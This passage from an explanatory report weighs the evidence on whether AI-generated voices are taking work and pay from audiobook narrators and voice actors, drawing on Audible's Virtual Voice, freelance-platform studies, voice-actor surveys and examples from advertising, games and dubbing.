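Some sellers even say that narrators will benefit. In 2023, Abramov of Speechki, an AI narration company, told Republic Asia Media that voice actors "will make more money, they will make more recordings". Audible says its studios hired more narrators in 2023 and 2024 than ever before. Those hiring records are good evidence against a sudden collapse, but they cover one employer and show how many narrators were hired, not their hours or pay. Both years were also before Audible opened AI narration to publishers in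 May 2025.

The other account is that synthetic voices take the lowest-paid jobs from newcomers. A new narrator often starts with self-published novels for a low fee or a share of royalties, and Virtual Voice was designed for those books. If that work disappears, established narrators could stay busy for years while fewer newcomers learn the trade. Audible's record hiring doesn't rule this out, because the company may have hired experienced people.

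Synthetic voices can lower narrators' rates even if the number of jobs doesn't fall. An author who can have a synthetic voice read a book for free can more easily negotiate a narrator's rate down from $200 per finished hour to $150. The narrator would then earn $500 less on a ten-hour book, but might not appear in any count of lost work.

Both accounts could be true at once. Low sales of AI audiobooks would not disprove the second, because a narrator loses the fee when an author chooses the software, even if nobody buys the book. Suppose 4 percent of 50,000 Virtual Voice books would otherwise have had a human narrator, the same as the share of self-published Kindle books that had audio in 2023. At $200 per finished hour and ten hours per book, narrators would have lost $4 million in fees, more than five times the AI narration revenue that the APA reports for 2025.

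The true share could be much higher than 4 percent, because authors who use Virtual Voice have already decided that they want an audiobook. The lost fees could also be lower, because many of these authors would have offered only a royalty share. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need four kinds of data:

- how many self-published books human narrators recorded each month before and after November 2023
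- whether authors who had previously hired a narrator switched to Virtual Voice for later books
- how many narrators were paid for their first book each year
- what rates narrators and authors agreed on, by genre and experience

Amazon has much of this information through Audible and ACX. Because it first offered Virtual Voice to a limited group of American authors, it could also compare how many narrators they hired afterward with how many similar, uninvited authors hired. If the invited authors hired fewer, the software was replacing people, but if both groups hired equally, most of the new audiobooks were additions to the human-narrated ones.

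Economists have done similar research on AI-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced authors who were active before large language models. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about self-published genre fiction. Reimers and Waldfogel's finding offers little reassurance to narrators because it concerns established authors, not beginners. Also, an author who switches to AI narration still sells books, but the narrator loses that work.

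### Evidence from other freelancers

The best evidence that AI reduces demand for freelancers comes from work other than narration. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted job postings on a large freelance platform into 116 groups of skills and compared demand after ChatGPT's launch with the trend expected without it. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below that trend, while demand for skills that it complemented or didn't affect grew.

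The steepest fall was in jobs lasting one to three weeks. A ten-hour audiobook is a job of that length, since it takes a narrator about 60 hours. This suggests that audiobook work could fall in a similar way, but clients may be quicker to accept a machine-written product description than a machine-read novel.

A study described by Brookings, an American research institute, found smaller losses. Freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI had 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less after new AI software came out in 2022. Earnings fell more than contracts, as one would expect from the narrators' account. But the losses were especially large among experienced freelancers, which is evidence against the idea that AI mainly threatens beginners.

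*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) offers one explanation for falling rates. The study used contracts on the freelance site Upwork to measure how well a worker's profile and hourly rate each predicted demand from clients. After ChatGPT's release, in the work most exposed to AI, the profile became a weaker predictor and the hourly rate a stronger one. If narration follows the same pattern, 20 years' experience will help a narrator less in negotiating pay, even with clients who still hire people.

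These studies compare work affected by AI with other work over the same period, so they can separate the effect of AI from a general slump better than any survey of voice actors can. However, they date the change from the release of ChatGPT, which produced text. Voice cloning improved on a different schedule, and a study built around ChatGPT might even classify audio work as barely affected and use it for comparison.

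Scores that rate how "exposed" each occupation is to AI would not fill this gap. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that they don't show how likely employers are to adopt the technology and have no direct link to wages. Narrators might well score high because software can read an audiobook aloud, but the score wouldn't show how many of them will be working next year.

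### What voice actors report

The most direct evidence on voice work is a survey by NAVA, the voice actors' association, in which 21 percent of respondents said they had knowingly lost work to AI-generated voices. In its press release, which appears in KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*, NAVA calls this a six percent increase from 2025, presumably meaning six percentage points, from 15 to 21.

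NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) collected 1,379 responses between January 22 and February 22, partly through social media posts and Facebook groups for voice actors. Its response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Voice actors angry about AI may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the percentage, but those who had already left the profession were less likely to see the survey, which would lower it.

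The word "knowingly" matters too, because voice actors can't always tell whether they lost a job to a synthetic voice. In the AI section of its survey, *The State of Voiceover* (2026), NAVA asked voice actors how they found out. One possible answer was that the client had told them a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, which is strong evidence. Another was that work from a client had stopped with little or no notice, which is weaker evidence because the client might have run out of money or hired someone else. Many others will never learn that they lost a job, because an author who chooses Virtual Voice doesn't notify the narrators they might have hired.

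The change between years is more informative than either percentage. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) had 1,305 responses and recruited people in much the same way, so similar biases probably affected both years. The six-point rise would be too large to be chance in random samples of that size, though these samples weren't random. It suggests that more people have lost work, but doesn't show how much they lost, since someone who lost one $100 job counts the same as someone who lost a career.

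Other surveys are less useful for measuring lost work:

- CREATe's *UK Audiovisual Performers* (2024) has a clearer sample, 2,469 members of the British Equity Collecting Society, which commissioned it. Nineteen percent had been asked for images or audio to make a digital double, and 8 percent had had one made without their consent, according to the University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earnings, finds UofG survey*. These figures show that replicas are common, not that they have replaced anyone, and they include screen actors.
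- *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025), from a British voice-over agency, found that 58 percent of its subscribers thought the industry unhealthy and 12 percent thought it healthy. They were less worried than a year earlier, but the question measured mood, and AI is only one thing that might affect it.
- A report in The Stage combines surveys of performers, musicians, authors, illustrators and photographers from 2023 to 2025. It describes job losses and falling incomes across the arts, but a photographer's lost commission is not evidence about narration.

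*PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 20 professional voice actors. The actors had between four and 20 years' experience, and voice work was their main profession, so the study leaves out people who have given it up. The interviews can show how actors lose work, but they can't measure how common such losses are.

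Several of the actors' problems started before they were hired. Online marketplaces let clients stay anonymous, and actors often can't tell a real audition from an attempt to collect recordings for a voice model. The actors looked for warning signs, such as a request for an unusually long sample. One actor thought an audiobook audition shouldn't need more than 60 seconds.

Another actor's agent asked a client to confirm that it wouldn't use a television recording for AI. The client refused, so the actor and the agent turned the job down. This actor lost work because of AI even though no synthetic voice replaced them, and a survey about replacement could miss that loss. Few of those interviewed had an agent to ask such questions, and less experienced actors were more likely to accept unclear terms.

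The evidence from China is weaker still. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports several cases of unauthorised cloning and lost contracts. An AI system wrote the summary from a press article, and the summary gives no total. But it describes a kind of loss that the studies of freelance writers couldn't detect, in which performers lose work to copies of their own voices.

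### Advertising, corporate narration, games and dubbing

Narrators and actors will probably lose work sooner where scripts are short and the audience doesn't care who is speaking. Liam Budd of the British actors' union Equity named online training courses, automated telephone menus and call-waiting messages as the work most at risk, according to ArtsProfessional. These jobs attract little public attention but can make up a large part of a voice actor's income. When fire safety rules change, for example, a company can have software read the new paragraph of its training course instead of booking the actor again.

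In the same article, Budd said that 93 percent of audio artists who answered an Equity survey saw AI as a threat to jobs. That figure measures fear and doesn't show how many had lost work. His list of vulnerable jobs is more useful because readers can check it against companies' spending on voice actors, if companies publish it.

Advertising platforms now offer synthetic voices to customers who may never have considered hiring an announcer. Amazon's Audio Generator, introduced in October 2024, turns a product page into a 30-second audio advertisement. A Google feature adds a synthetic voice-over to advertisers' videos that have no voice track. Rijo reports that the feature was on by default and that advertisers had until March 20, 2026 to opt out.

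Google's feature fits the view that synthetic voices add narration where there was none, because a silent video had no announcer to replace. But some advertisers would eventually have paid for a voice, and now they have one without having chosen to add it. Those lost jobs would be almost impossible to trace, because no actor ever heard about them.

There is some evidence that marketers have adopted synthetic voices quickly. In Adobe's *Consumer perceptions of AI-generated music in advertising*, 22 percent of marketers surveyed used AI voice-overs and another 16 percent used both AI voices and AI music, 38 percent in all. Nearly half mentioned faster production as a benefit, and 41 percent cost. This is weak evidence of lost work, because Adobe sells AI tools and marketers who have used a synthetic voice may still hire actors.

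Job losses in games and dubbing are harder to assess because reliable counts of lost parts are scarce. In games, synthetic voices may first replace actors in minor roles, such as guards and shopkeepers who speak a few lines each, since players would notice a new voice for the hero much sooner. Those small parts are useful to actors who are starting out.

Dubbing could change more suddenly than audiobooks. Thousands of authors each decide whether to hire a narrator, and some will keep hiring one out of loyalty or because they like the result. But a streaming service that adopts AI dubbing for a series can drop every local actor in a language with one decision.
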